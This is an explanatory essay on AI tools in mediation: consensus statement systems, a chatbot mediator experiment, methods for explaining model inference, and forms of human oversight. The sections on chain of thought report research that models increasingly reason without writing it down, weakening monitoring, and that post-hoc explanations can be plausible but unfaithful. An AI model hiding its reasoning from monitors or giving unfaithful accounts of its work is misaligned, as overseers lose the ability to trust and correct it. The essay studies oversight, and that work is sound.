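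Another option is to use predictions for the early rounds and real votes for the last one. Konya and colleagues did this between April and July 2024 with Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, all of them working for peace organisations. After a dialogue on Remesh, a program looked for statements with support on every side. One of its measures was the lowest level of agreement in any group:

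score(s) = the smallest of a(s, G) over all groups G,

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. A statement with 95% support on one side and 40% on the other scores 40%. A GPT-4 model condensed the winning statements, with instructions to keep the participants' words. Native speakers compared the results with the originals, and people from every side approved the final list.

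All participants then voted on every statement on that list, and the organisers counted the votes without any inference. In the joint round, with about 120 people, five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement on every side. An outsider with the ballots could redo this count in a spreadsheet. If the predictions wrongly marked a statement as unpopular, it never reached the ballot, so the vote could not correct the mistake. The organisers knew this and also selected statements with a second method, but that method fits a model to the votes too. They describe the project as a case study with little chance to run controlled comparisons, and every participant was already a peacebuilder.

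### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, from Google DeepMind, both writes the statements and predicts what people will think of them. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it mostly on groups of about five people, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person had five minutes to write an opinion privately, and the opinions averaged 65 words.

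One language model read all the opinions and wrote candidate statements for the group, for instance 32. A second model took each person's opinion with each candidate in turn and predicted how much that person would agree with the candidate. This produced a predicted ranking of the candidates for each person, and a counting rule combined the rankings to choose a winner. The participants ranked a few of the best candidates themselves, then wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine used the criticisms to write new candidates, and the participants ranked again. Finally, they chose between the first winner and the revised one.

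*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as the counting rule. The method compares candidate statements two at a time, and a statement that beats each of the others by a majority wins. If the majorities form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. It also prevents several near-identical statements from splitting the vote.

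Suppose three people have to choose between statements A, B and C, and their true rankings, best first, are:

- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: B, A, C

Persons 2 and 3 prefer B to A, and all three prefer B to C, so B wins. Now suppose the model predicts the first two rankings correctly but predicts A, B, C for Person 3, swapping two statements that this person may like almost equally. Persons 1 and 3 now appear to prefer A to both B and C, so A wins. Anyone can check both counts by hand, but not why the model predicted that Person 3 would prefer A.

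When the researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, they found that the simulated election (the predicted rankings and the count) contributed most to producing statements that people endorsed. DeepMind published the questions and the data from the experiments, so an outsider can recount the participants' real rankings, but would need the trained models to repeat the predictions. The start and end of the process are easier to inspect, because any participant can read the statement and judge whether it is fair to what they wrote. Participants cannot see the candidate statements that lost the simulated election, though they might have preferred one of them.

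To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. These volunteers were taught to write group statements and promised a bonus for each one their group preferred. The groups modestly preferred the machine's statements. These were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

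People also preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. They might simply have been rewarding their own effort, so as a check, another 50 groups wrote criticisms and then compared statements from a machine that had received the criticisms with statements from one that hadn't. They ranked the statements made with the criticisms higher.

The groups' views also moved closer together. The margin between the two sides of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. Unanimity rose by similar amounts in all three main sets of groups. A group counted as unanimous if everyone ended up on the same side of the question, even if they didn't all accept the statement. Only reading other people's opinions had no such effect in a further 75 groups. The team repeated the experiment with a representative sample of 200 British residents and got similar results.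 On five of the nine questions in the repeat experiment, views tended to shift the same way across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the statements favoured the majority. The minority made up 29% of a divided group on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. These results are encouraging, but the weights come from another language model, which placed opinions and statements on a numerical scale from "disagree" to "agree". The model's ratings of people's opinions explained 41% of the variation in where people placed themselves. The weights are useful for checking average bias but unreliable for judging whether a particular statement was fair.

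*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free discussion that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas had in mind. This objection has less force in mediation, where the parties have come to look for an agreement. Insincerity is a more serious problem. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that nobody has fully tested how the machine performs when people misstate their opinions, and that an extreme opinion might have extra influence. A party to a lawsuit has much more to gain from exaggerating than the British volunteers did, and the second model predicts rankings from what the party chooses to write.

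In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues accept that opacity can undermine the legitimacy of such statements, and that predictions may be less accurate for people who do not write standard English. They suggest showing participants the predictions so that each person can correct their own. In the example above, Person 3 would see A at the top of the list and move B above it, and B would win again. This would let parties easily inspect the one step that only they can judge, though a party could also use it to misreport its preferences. For large groups, Tessler and colleagues propose a method they have not yet tested: splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, and then combining the statements in two further rounds. People could read the statement at every level and see where their view had dropped out.

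### A chatbot mediator

A chatbot that mediates a live conversation outputs a message that the parties read straight away, with no count of votes at the end. The system Hale and Gratch tested in their 2026 experiment works in a fairly typical way. The dispute was a role-play about a basketball jersey. The buyer thinks the seller sent the wrong one and wants a refund, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and both have posted bad reviews of each other.

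People wrote the mediator's instructions, which list five reasons to step in: personal attacks, deadlock, misunderstanding, an impossible demand, or a request from one of the parties. They also tell the mediator to let the parties settle the matter themselves if they can. The instructions are in plain English, and a party could inspect all of them in a minute. The human mediators in the experiment read the same text.

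After each message, a small model, GPT-5 mini, read the conversation and rated the need for intervention from one to ten. If the rating was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message to the parties. The researchers chose seven because, on earlier recorded disputes, that threshold had led to more interventions in those that ended in deadlock. Anyone can easily repeat the comparison with seven, but only OpenAI has the weights of the model that produces the rating.

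GPT-5 writes its message one word fragment at a time. It gives every possible next fragment a score, *z*, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

The setting T is called the temperature. In an invented example, the mediator has written "Would you consider a" and can continue only with "refund" (score 2), "return" (score 1) or "discount" (score 0). At a temperature of 1, which Hale and Gratch used, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The program picks a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. An early pick affects everything after it, so one run might propose a refund and another the return of the jersey.

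Repeating an output exactly would require the model's weights, the full text it received and a record of the random picks. With a commercial model, an outsider can usually only run the same conversation again and see how much the answers vary. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* shows how to do this for answers on a scale. The researchers asked the model the standard version of each question ten times for each simulated respondent, saved every answer and used the most common one. Ties were rare. An auditor could do the same with the mediator's ratings to find out whether a rating of seven came up every time or was sometimes an eight, which would have brought in the mediator.

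This works less well for messages, because there is no most common message when each is worded differently. An auditor could still sort 20 reruns by what they propose. If 19 proposed a refund, that would suggest the system usually proposes one in that situation. But reruns cannot show how the talks would have gone with a different message, because the parties replied only to the one they received.

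In the experiment, GPT-4o played the buyer in every dispute. Each human seller divided 100 points among the issues beforehand, and the mediator could see both sides' points. About half the time, chance alone would produce differences in the failure rate at least as large as those Hale and Gratch found (p = 0.53). The AI stepped in 7.1 times per dispute and the novice human mediators 6.2 times, so the AI proposed more trade-offs mainly because of the content of its messages rather than their number.

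The finding that the AI calmed people is statistically stronger, but it depends on another opaque step. GPT-4.1 rated the emotions in each message, and the sellers' average score for negative emotion fell from 0.24 before the AI's interventions to 0.18 after them, while the score did not fall significantly with human mediators. Hale and Gratch had people rate 50 of the messages, and their ratings correlated with the model's at 0.58 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.03 for fear. The negative score combines all three emotions, so the result is reasonably good evidence about anger but almost none about fear.

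They also measured the quality of the deals. To calculate a party's score, they multiplied the points it had assigned to each issue by how far it got its way on that issue, from 0 to 1, and added up the results. The AI seemed to produce better combined scores than the novices when the parties cared about different things, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

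Unlike the messages, these scores are easy to recompute. The AI buyer gave 57 points to the refund and 16 to the removal of the seller's review. The average seller gave about 39 to avoiding a refund and 30 to the removal of the buyer's review. If both reviews are removed and nobody apologises, a full refund gives the buyer 57 + 16 = 73 points and the seller 30, a total of 103. A half refund gives the buyer about 45 and the seller about 50, a total of about 94 after rounding. The full refund has the higher combined score, although many sellers would call the half refund fairer.

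## What explanations reveal about a model's inference

A mediator who can neither recompute a step nor judge it by its input and output can ask for an explanation. Many systems will immediately supply one in good prose. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) identifies two main purposes for explanations of automated decisions in European law and in philosophy. An explanation may give people grounds to trust the system or help them act, for instance by contesting a decision, but a false explanation can do neither properly.

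### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a party in talks about a port tells the mediator, "We will not sign unless all foreign troops leave by 1 March." An AI system summarises this as a wish for the troops to leave in the spring. When the mediator asks why, the system generates the explanation that the party had shown some flexibility about dates in an earlier session.

That explanation is plausible. A careful note-taker might have given the same one, and the party may well have been flexible. But an explanation is faithful only if it names what actually produced the output. The softer wording could have come from an instruction to use neutral language, or from a tendency the model learned from polite text during training. A mediator who believes the stated reason will reread the notes of the earlier session. If the instruction was the real cause, it has probably softened other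 demands too, and the mediator should check the rest of the summary instead.

The mediator could test the stated reason by removing the earlier session from the input and generating the summary again, preferably 20 times, because the wording varies at random. If the summary still softens the demand, the earlier session wasn't necessary, and the explanation is at best incomplete. If the summary states the demand at full strength once the instruction is removed, the instruction was at least part of the cause.

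The reasons a model gives after an output are unreliable because it produces them in a second inference, which takes the conversation so far as input and generates a likely answer to "why?". Developers train models to give answers that people find helpful, which favours plausible reasons, and ordinary training doesn't compare those reasons with the earlier computation. The reasons may still partly reflect that computation, since Anthropic reported evidence in October 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states. *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters* (Barot, 2024) describes tests of a model on clinical cases that included medical images. The model chose the right diagnosis very often, sometimes more often than physicians, but it had trouble interpreting the images and often gave flawed reasoning for a correct diagnosis.

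### Scores for the words that mattered

Another approach is to change the input, run the model again and measure how far the output moves. Each input word then gets a score for its influence. Two popular methods of this type are LIME, which studies the model's behaviour close to the actual input, and SHAP, which compares the actual input with some baseline, such as a blank text. SHAP imagines adding the words one at a time, in every possible order:

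score(w) = the average, over all orders, of f(earlier words and w) − f(earlier words),

where f is the model's output.

An invented model rates the firmness of a demand from 0 to 1. It gives 0.9 to a demand containing the words "must" and "immediately". The rating stays at 0.9 if either word is deleted and falls to 0.1 if both are. Deleting one word at a time therefore gives each word a score of zero. Under SHAP, whichever word is added first raises the rating by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each word averages 0.4 across the two orders. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a party who saw only one of the results would not know that.

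Computing exact SHAP scores is impractical for real texts. Even a 65-word opinion has 2⁶⁵ subsets of words, about 37 billion billion, so programs estimate the scores from a sample. No person would write many of the shortened texts in that sample, so the scores partly reflect how the model responds to gibberish.

The method also works better for a single rating than for a paragraph. A 10,000-word file and a 200-word summary produce two million pairs of input and output words to score, and somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. Even an accurate score only shows which input words influenced the output. The mediator could learn from a high score for "March" that the date affected the summary, but not why the model turned it into "the spring".

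### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

Many recent language models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Unlike a reason given afterwards, this text can influence the answer, because it becomes part of the input for every later word. If the model had written that the deadline was firm and then left it out of the summary, the mediator would know that the omission happened late in the process.

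*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from two properties that are easier to measure. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and it has good coverage if it contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its output. A model could write a clear argument that leads a reader to the right answer, even though the model reached that answer in a different way. Training can widen the gap between the written reasoning and how the model reached its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that when developers train a model to produce final answers that look good, they may also change the written reasoning, because many of the same weights produce both.

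Recent evidence suggests that visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some of the changes came faster than they had expected.

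OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the trend to the first stage of training. Models that predict text better after that stage can also do more reasoning without writing it down. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to rely on as models grow more intelligent. That would be a problem for anyone waiting for better models, because the improvements that produce better drafts would also make the models' written reasoning less informative.

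For many mediation tasks, though, the written reasoning may never have been complete. Replacing "will not sign unless" with "would like" takes little computation, so a model can do it while writing the sentence, after a page of reasoning about troop numbers that never mentions tone. The written reasoning is probably more useful for a long task, such as working out which of 12 draft clauses conflict, because the model benefits from writing down its intermediate results.

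### Tracing the computation inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal computation instead of its words. One method is circuit tracing, which *Circuit Tracing* demonstrated on simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model. Researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the model. The substitute breaks the model's internal activity into many "features", only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. They then draw an attribution graph for one prompt, with lines running from the input words through the active features to the possible next words. A line's value is the activity of the feature at its start multiplied by the strength of the connection. For example, a "deadline" feature with an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.2 would add 0.6 to whatever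 it connects to.

In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released a free version for models with public weights and said that the graphs "(partially)" show the steps behind an output. A mediator who rents a commercial model over the internet cannot use this version. Even on short, simple prompts, the graphs capture only a fraction of the computation, partly because the basic method takes the model's attention as given. Attention is the mechanism that selects which earlier words to draw on, so the basic graph can't explain why the model drew on the neutral-language instruction and not on the party's deadline, which is much of what the mediator wants to know.

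Long conversations create a further problem. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, worked with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. The standard technique represents each word fragment with about 128 active features, which makes 128,000 for a reply of 1,000 fragments, and a full graph repeats this at layer after layer. They instead averaged the model's internal activity over a whole reply and represented the average with 128 features. To measure what each technique missed, they calculated

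error = average of |x − x̂|² / average of |x|²,

where x is the model's real internal activity and x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features.

The standard technique missed 16.2% of the activity behind individual fragments, and the new one missed 9.7% of the average activity across a reply. When Der and colleagues used the new features to rebuild individual fragments, the error was 180%, worse than the 100% they would have got by guessing zero. Features that describe the overall style of a summary are therefore little help in explaining why one verb changed. A combined design had errors of 11.6% for whole replies and 16.7% for fragments, so one technique may be able to rebuild both well. These figures measure how much activity a technique rebuilds, not how much of an output researchers can explain. A technique can rebuild 84% of the activity and still miss the part that softened the demand,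 and someone also has to understand the features.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into small components and looked for the few that each input needs. They then removed the supposedly unnecessary components in whatever combination changed the output most. If even that barely changes the output, there is good reason to think the remaining components produced it. This is a stricter test of faithfulness than most. The researchers could follow how the model chose between pronouns such as "his" and "her" or closed a bracket, and they changed its predictions about emotions by editing weights by hand. The model had four layers and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth of the size of Steerling-8B, and the researchers say more work remains before anyone understands how networks use their weights.

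Some researchers use such tools to check written reasoning. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each written step, and *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) looks for differences between the text and the internal computation. Others have lowered their ambitions. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says his team now judges its work by whether it helps with testable safety problems on current models. That standard seems sensible for mediation too, because people can find out whether a model treats two parties differently without understanding the whole model. For now, a mediator who wanted to investigate one sentence would need an open model, a specialist and a lot of time, and would then depend on the specialist's reading of the graph.

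### When the explainer and the recipient want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that better tools will not necessarily help a party if someone with other interests chooses which explanation to show. In a cooperative setting, such as a team looking for faults in its own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank rejecting a loan application, the applicant wants evidence of unfair treatment, while the bank wants an explanation that nobody can challenge.

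The bank can choose among many defensible explanations, so it doesn't have to lie. Bordt and colleagues applied four standard explanation methods to one model's prediction, which used 12 facts about a person. One version of SHAP attributed a large share of the influence to the first fact, while another method, DiCE, ranked the ninth highest. Changing the model also changes the explanation. Two models that agreed on 94% of diabetes predictions received different SHAP explanations even for a case where their predictions matched. SHAP also compares each person with a reference group, and in a constructed example, changing the group shifted nearly all the influence from one fact to another.

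Explanations of the form "you would have got the loan if your income had been higher" are no more reliable. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for every person in a set of German credit records, which listed 20 facts about each. In a deposit dispute, a company could tell a tenant that the proposed refund would have been larger with dated photographs. It might be equally true that the refund would have been larger if the tenant had written in more fluent English, but the company has no reason to mention that.

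Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model's decision has no single true reason, so nobody can show that one of two reasonable explanations is the correct one. An examiner can still reject an explanation that fails a direct test, as the mediator could in the port example, but several may pass, and the provider can choose among them. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise an examiner who can put questions to the system to ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly. They expect simple, interpretable models to escape most of this criticism, but leave that for others to confirm.

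### Whether mediation is such a setting

Mediation doesn't fit neatly into either category. A mediator and a developer who test a tool together on practice cases are in a cooperative setting, or close to one, because both want to find its faults. But a developer trying to sell the tool to that mediator has a reason to choose explanations that make it look good. The mediator and a party both want an agreement, but the mediator may care mostly about reaching one, while the party may care mostly about its terms. This difference probably matters most when the mediator pushes hard for a settlement.

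The most open conflict of interest is between the parties themselves. If the system explains which of one side's arguments shaped a proposal, the other side can use that to game the system. An explanation can also pressure a party. A proposal is harder to refuse when a party is told that it's the one both sides are most likely to accept, whether or not the system chose it for that reason.

Two features of mediation weaken the comparison with the bank. A rejected applicant may need an explanation to challenge the decision, whereas a party to mediation can simply refuse a proposal and say what is wrong with it. Some mediators also deal with the same parties for a long time, and Bordt and colleagues note that a provider risks losing trust by giving a false explanation only if the relationship continues. A UN envoy who meets the same delegations for years has much to lose by giving a misleading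 reason. A company that handles a tenant's single deposit dispute has less to lose, although its reputation still matters.

Even when everyone is honest, confidentiality can conflict with explaining a draft faithfully. Suppose a draft includes foreign monitors because one side privately told the mediator that it could accept them. A faithful explanation to the other side would reveal that confidence. The mediator could instead give a reason it can share, such as the use of monitors in similar ceasefires, but that explanation would be merely plausible if the private remark was the actual reason for the clause. Saying that part of the reason is confidential would be more honest, though it might prompt the other side to guess. Advances in interpretability cannot remove this conflict, because the problem is who may hear the explanation.

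Bordt and colleagues' argument therefore applies fairly well to explanations that a party receives during bargaining, and much less to those a mediator uses to check a tool. Their experiments used only tables of facts about people. Free text probably allows at least as wide a range of defensible explanations, because someone must also decide whether to score words, sentences or whole documents.

### What a partial explanation can still do

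An explanation can still expose an error even if it is incomplete or unfaithful. In the port example, the system's explanation was that the party had been flexible in an earlier session. The party can check the notes and answer that it was discussing a different deadline. Even if the remark had nothing to do with the softer wording, the exchange has uncovered a misunderstanding that could have caused trouble later in the talks.

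Research on written reasoning supports the reply. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking only at its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of good cases it correctly leaves alone. The paper found that most models could be monitored fairly easily, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning was easier to check. However, the monitor was another language model, and the tests covered misbehaviour, not slanted summaries. They also predate newer models that do more without writing out their reasoning.

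Internal features can also point to mistakes. Der and colleagues examined a reply that said 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, when the answer is 88. One of the features active for the whole reply was labelled as incorrect answers to this type of puzzle, which the standard features had missed. They picked the example by hand to illustrate the contrast, and another language model wrote the labels, so the example doesn't show how often such a warning would be right. A warning on a page's summary would still give a mediator a reason to reread the page.

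Bordt and colleagues could answer that direct tests would find the same faults. A mediator can swap the two parties' names in a statement, have the model summarise each version 20 times and count how often the summary softens the demand. If this happens 15 times under one name and 4 times under the other, the problem is clear without any explanation. But somebody must first think of testing the names, and an explanation can suggest it, for instance by giving a militia's name a high importance score. A party usually can't run such tests itself, so the mediator or an auditor the mediator allows in would have to run them. Whether mediators would follow up such clues, or find the explanation reassuring and stop looking, is a separate question.

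## Levels of human oversight over inference

A mediator who can't explain why a model softened a party's demand in a summary can still compare the summary with the notes, rewrite the instructions, reject the summary or stop using the model. These forms of oversight differ in what the overseer has to know, how long they take and which mistakes they catch. Most of them act on the input or output of an inference, and hardly any on the inference itself.

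### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence how the system runs or what effects it has. They take its main purpose to be reducing risk. On that basis, they propose that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

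- Causal power: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it.
- Self-control: the overseer can choose any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

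In the port example, the AI system's summary turned a firm deadline of 1 March into a wish for the spring. A mediator who sees the summary before the other side does has causal power, but one whose corrections the software discards has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. To have epistemic access, the mediator must know what the party said about the deadline. The mediator's self-control can fail at the end of a 14-hour session, and a mediator who is quietly glad that the demand now sounds easier to meet may have the wrong intentions.

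On this account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so an organisation can't fairly blame an overseer it appointed who lacks one of them. The conditions also affect one another. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice also felt less knowledgeable.

Opacity reduces a mediator's epistemic access but not their causal power, since they can refuse a draft without understanding it. That power is of little use without knowledge. For example, a mediator who refused one draft in ten at random would stop about a tenth of all drafts, whether good or bad.

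However, Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to know only enough to reduce the risk. A mediator with the original notes can see that the deadline is missing and put it back without knowing why the model dropped it. Opacity does more harm when nobody can recognise the error from the output, as with a prediction that a party would accept foreign monitors. It also does harm when the remedy depends on the cause, because whatever made the model drop the deadline may also have made it soften other demands.

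The overseer's intentions are a particular problem in mediation. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts when the overseer also uses the system to make decisions, as when a hiring manager has to watch for unfairness while looking for the best candidates. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, a post by a member of a Brazilian committee drafting guidelines on AI, notes that the "human in the loop" in mediation is the mediator, not a separate reviewer. So the person checking the summary is often the one who wants a settlement and chose the tool to save time. Better working conditions help with motivation, but *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

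### Choices made before the model runs

The choice of method has the widest effect of any form of oversight. Designers who use a published formula instead of a learned model remove most of the opacity before anyone checks an output, and those who choose a model with public weights make it possible to rerun an analysis later. To choose well, the overseer has to know the alternatives and how each tends to fail at the task. That usually means hiring an expert or running a comparison, but a mediation centre can spread the cost over all its later cases.

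A good choice of method can prevent whole kinds of error. SIMC's assistant MAIA doesn't search the web, so it can't pick up a false story from there about one of the parties. But the choice of method can't guarantee that a particular summary is right. MAIA also uses models from several providers, which McLaughlin notes makes it less dependent on any one of them. However, good results with one provider's model don't show that another's is reliable, so SIMC has to test each.

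Most mediators buy a finished product and can only accept or reject it. They usually have more influence over its instructions, but even an expert has to test these to learn what they do. Writing them might take an hour, and testing them on a few old or invented cases might take a day. Instructions are good for correcting a tendency somebody has already noticed, as when Bergen and Kraus rewrote theirs to make their chatbot less agreeable, but they don't help with a tendency nobody has thought of.

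The Singapore Mediation Centre's *Prompt Engineering for Mediators*, a 2026 guide from an organisation separate from SIMC, contains sample instructions for many tasks. One instruction, for rewording hostile statements, is not to "soften a genuine deadline or condition into something vague", which is what went wrong in the port example. This would probably reduce the number of softened deadlines, but a model can fail to follow an instruction, so the mediator still has to check the result. Another is to give the source document for every event in a chronology, which makes checking much quicker, provided the model names the right document.

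An overseer can also test how much the result depends on the input. Slaw's *AI in Mediation: The Tool Is Not the Process* (2026), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, warns that a summary may give more weight to one party's version just because that party's brief is longer or better written. It suggests varying the instructions and comparing the outputs. A mediator could also reverse the order of the parties' briefs, or cut them to the same length, and see whether the summary's balance changes.

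Numerical settings need more care because their names can mislead. A low temperature makes a model's wording more repeatable, which is useful to an auditor but doesn't make the wording accurate. At a low temperature, a model with a strong tendency to soften deadlines may soften them nearly every time. Vendors also often add instructions that the mediator never sees, so a mediator can control every visible setting and still not know everything the model has been told to do.

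### Results between steps and inside a step

When a pipeline has several steps, an overseer can inspect what each one passes to the next. In the Yemen project, a mediator could look up which comments the program had filed under "The South". Tessler and colleagues have proposed letting participants in the Habermas Machine check the predicted rankings. Such checks require that the overseer knows what each step should produce and that the designer has saved the results in a readable form.

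The work of oversight grows quickly with the number of people and steps. With five participants and 32 candidate statements, the Habermas Machine makes 160 predictions in a single round. One overseer would soon tire of checking them, and would have to guess what the participants thought. Each participant could more easily check the 32 predictions about their own views, which they know better than an overseer does. Sterz and colleagues suggest using software to select which outputs a person should review. This saves time, but someone then has to check occasionally that the software isn't missing bad outputs.

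Inspecting intermediate results can catch a mistake before it affects later steps, and it shows which step to repair. It can't divide a single inference into readable parts. When a language model summarizes 20 pages of notes, the mediator can read the notes and the summary, but the process between them consists of billions of multiplications. Written reasoning and circuit tracing reveal only part of that process.

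Mediators can hardly oversee the inference itself at present, if that means knowing why the model is heading towards an output and correcting it on the way. Changing the temperature alters the inference but doesn't explain it. They can, however, oversee the material and instructions that go in and the text or figures that come out. This is enough for many tasks. People use pocket calculators without following the circuits because they can check the answers another way. Mediators can also check a summary independently, but they usually can't check a model's guess at a party's lowest acceptable offer.

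### Checking an output against its source

To check a summary, an overseer needs the source material, knowledge of its language and a sense of what matters to the parties. They don't need to know anything about AI. Slaw advises confirming that the summary hasn't added, omitted or distorted anything important.

Additions and distortions in a summary take much less time to find than omissions. Suppose a summary of a 1,107-page file contains 60 statements, each with a page reference. At two minutes each, a mediator can check all of them in two hours. To find out whether anything important is missing, the mediator has to read the file, which would take more than 18 hours at a minute a page. Asking each party whether the summary of its own position is complete is quicker, although a party may use the opportunity to improve its case.

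The order in which people read also matters, because the first figure or account they see can pull their later judgement towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. One remedy Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show overseers the AI's output only after they have formed their own view. The mediator who found MAIA useful only after reading all the materials in effect did this. With long files, this remedy is practical only for a few central questions.

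Comparing the output with the source can't reveal a fault in the source. If the note-taker missed a condition or the translator weakened it, a summary can match the notes and still be wrong. Some outputs, such as an estimate that a fair settlement would be between $40,000 and $55,000, have no source to compare them with. For such figures, Slaw recommends listing the assumptions and testing them against reliable information. The mediator could, for example, change the assumed chance of winning in court from 60% to 50% and see how far the range moves. This shows how much the range depends on that assumption, but not whether the assumption is right.

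### Testing many outputs

Nobody can check every output of a system that sorts thousands of answers, but an overseer can check a random sample. Suppose a program has filed 10,000 answers from an online consultation by topic. The overseer picks 59 at random, reads them and finds that the program filed all of them correctly. If 5% of the outputs were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct ones would be

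0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048,

or just under 5%. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the outputs are wrong. With 58 checks the chance would be 5.1%, slightly too high. The confidence describes the test, not this particular program: about one in 20 programs with a 5% error rate would pass by luck.

The general rule for a clean sample is

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

where n is the number of checks and p is the error rate that the overseer wants to rule out. Ruling out an error rate of 1% takes 299 checks. At five minutes each, 59 checks take about five hours and 299 take about 25. The numbers would be almost the same for a million answers, which is why sampling suits large consultations. If the overseer wants to allow for one error and still reach the same conclusion about the 5% rate, the sample has to contain 93 outputs. They must decide this before they start, because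 extending a failed test until it passes would make the result look better than it is.

A small group can disappear from such a sample. Suppose 3% of the answers are in a dialect that the program handles badly. The chance that a random sample of 59 contains none of them is

0.97⁵⁹ ≈ 0.166,

or about one in six. If the program misfiled every answer in that dialect and no others, the overall error rate would be 3%. The claim that fewer than 5% of the outputs are wrong would be true, and 300 people would have had their answers misfiled. If it misfiled half of them, the system would pass the test about 41% of the time.

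The overseer can solve this by drawing a separate sample of 59 answers from the dialect group, which supports the same claim about that group alone. This requires knowing that the group exists and which answers belong to it. In a civil war, keeping a list of who speaks which dialect may be dangerous. The overseer also needs a checker who reads the dialect, who may be hard to find for the same reason that the model had little text to learn from.

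Even with a well-designed sample, the result depends on how many errors the checker notices. If the checker notices only half of them, 59 clean checks show that fewer than 10% of the outputs are wrong, rather than fewer than 5%. The overseer also has to define an error beforehand. Unless serious errors are counted separately, a mistyped date counts the same as a lost ceasefire condition. The result is also little evidence of whether any one summary is correct. When a single mistake could end the talks, it is better to check every output. According to McLaughlin, SIMC's safeguards for MAIA include human checking of all outputs before use.

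Most individual mediators don't have 59 comparable outputs, so this kind of testing is a job for mediation centres, vendors or auditors. Because MAIA deletes data after five minutes of inactivity, SIMC would need to test it on invented disputes, or on files that the parties had agreed to let it keep. McLaughlin mentions independent accuracy tests with published results, like food labels, as one option for regulators to discuss. The results would apply only to the version tested, and vendors update their models often.

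### Approving, refusing and stopping

An approver decides whether anyone may use an output or show it to the parties. This gives the approver causal power but no new information. If nobody has compared the summary with the notes, approving it does not make it more accurate. The approver needs to know what earlier checks found and what would happen if the output were wrong. Approval takes hours unless it is a formality, in which case it takes a few seconds.

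Approvers can catch visibly unsuitable outputs, such as an insulting phrase or a proposal that breaks a confidence. But they can't judge alternatives they never saw, such as the Habermas Machine's losing candidates. Showing them the best three or four candidates would help, though it would give them more to read.

The rules for refusing an output affect how often overseers do so. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after overriding a system may accept an output when they can't explain what is wrong with it. This is especially likely with an opaque model, because the overseer may have only a well-founded suspicion. A mediation centre could ask for a short reason for every approval or refusal, so that neither is easier.

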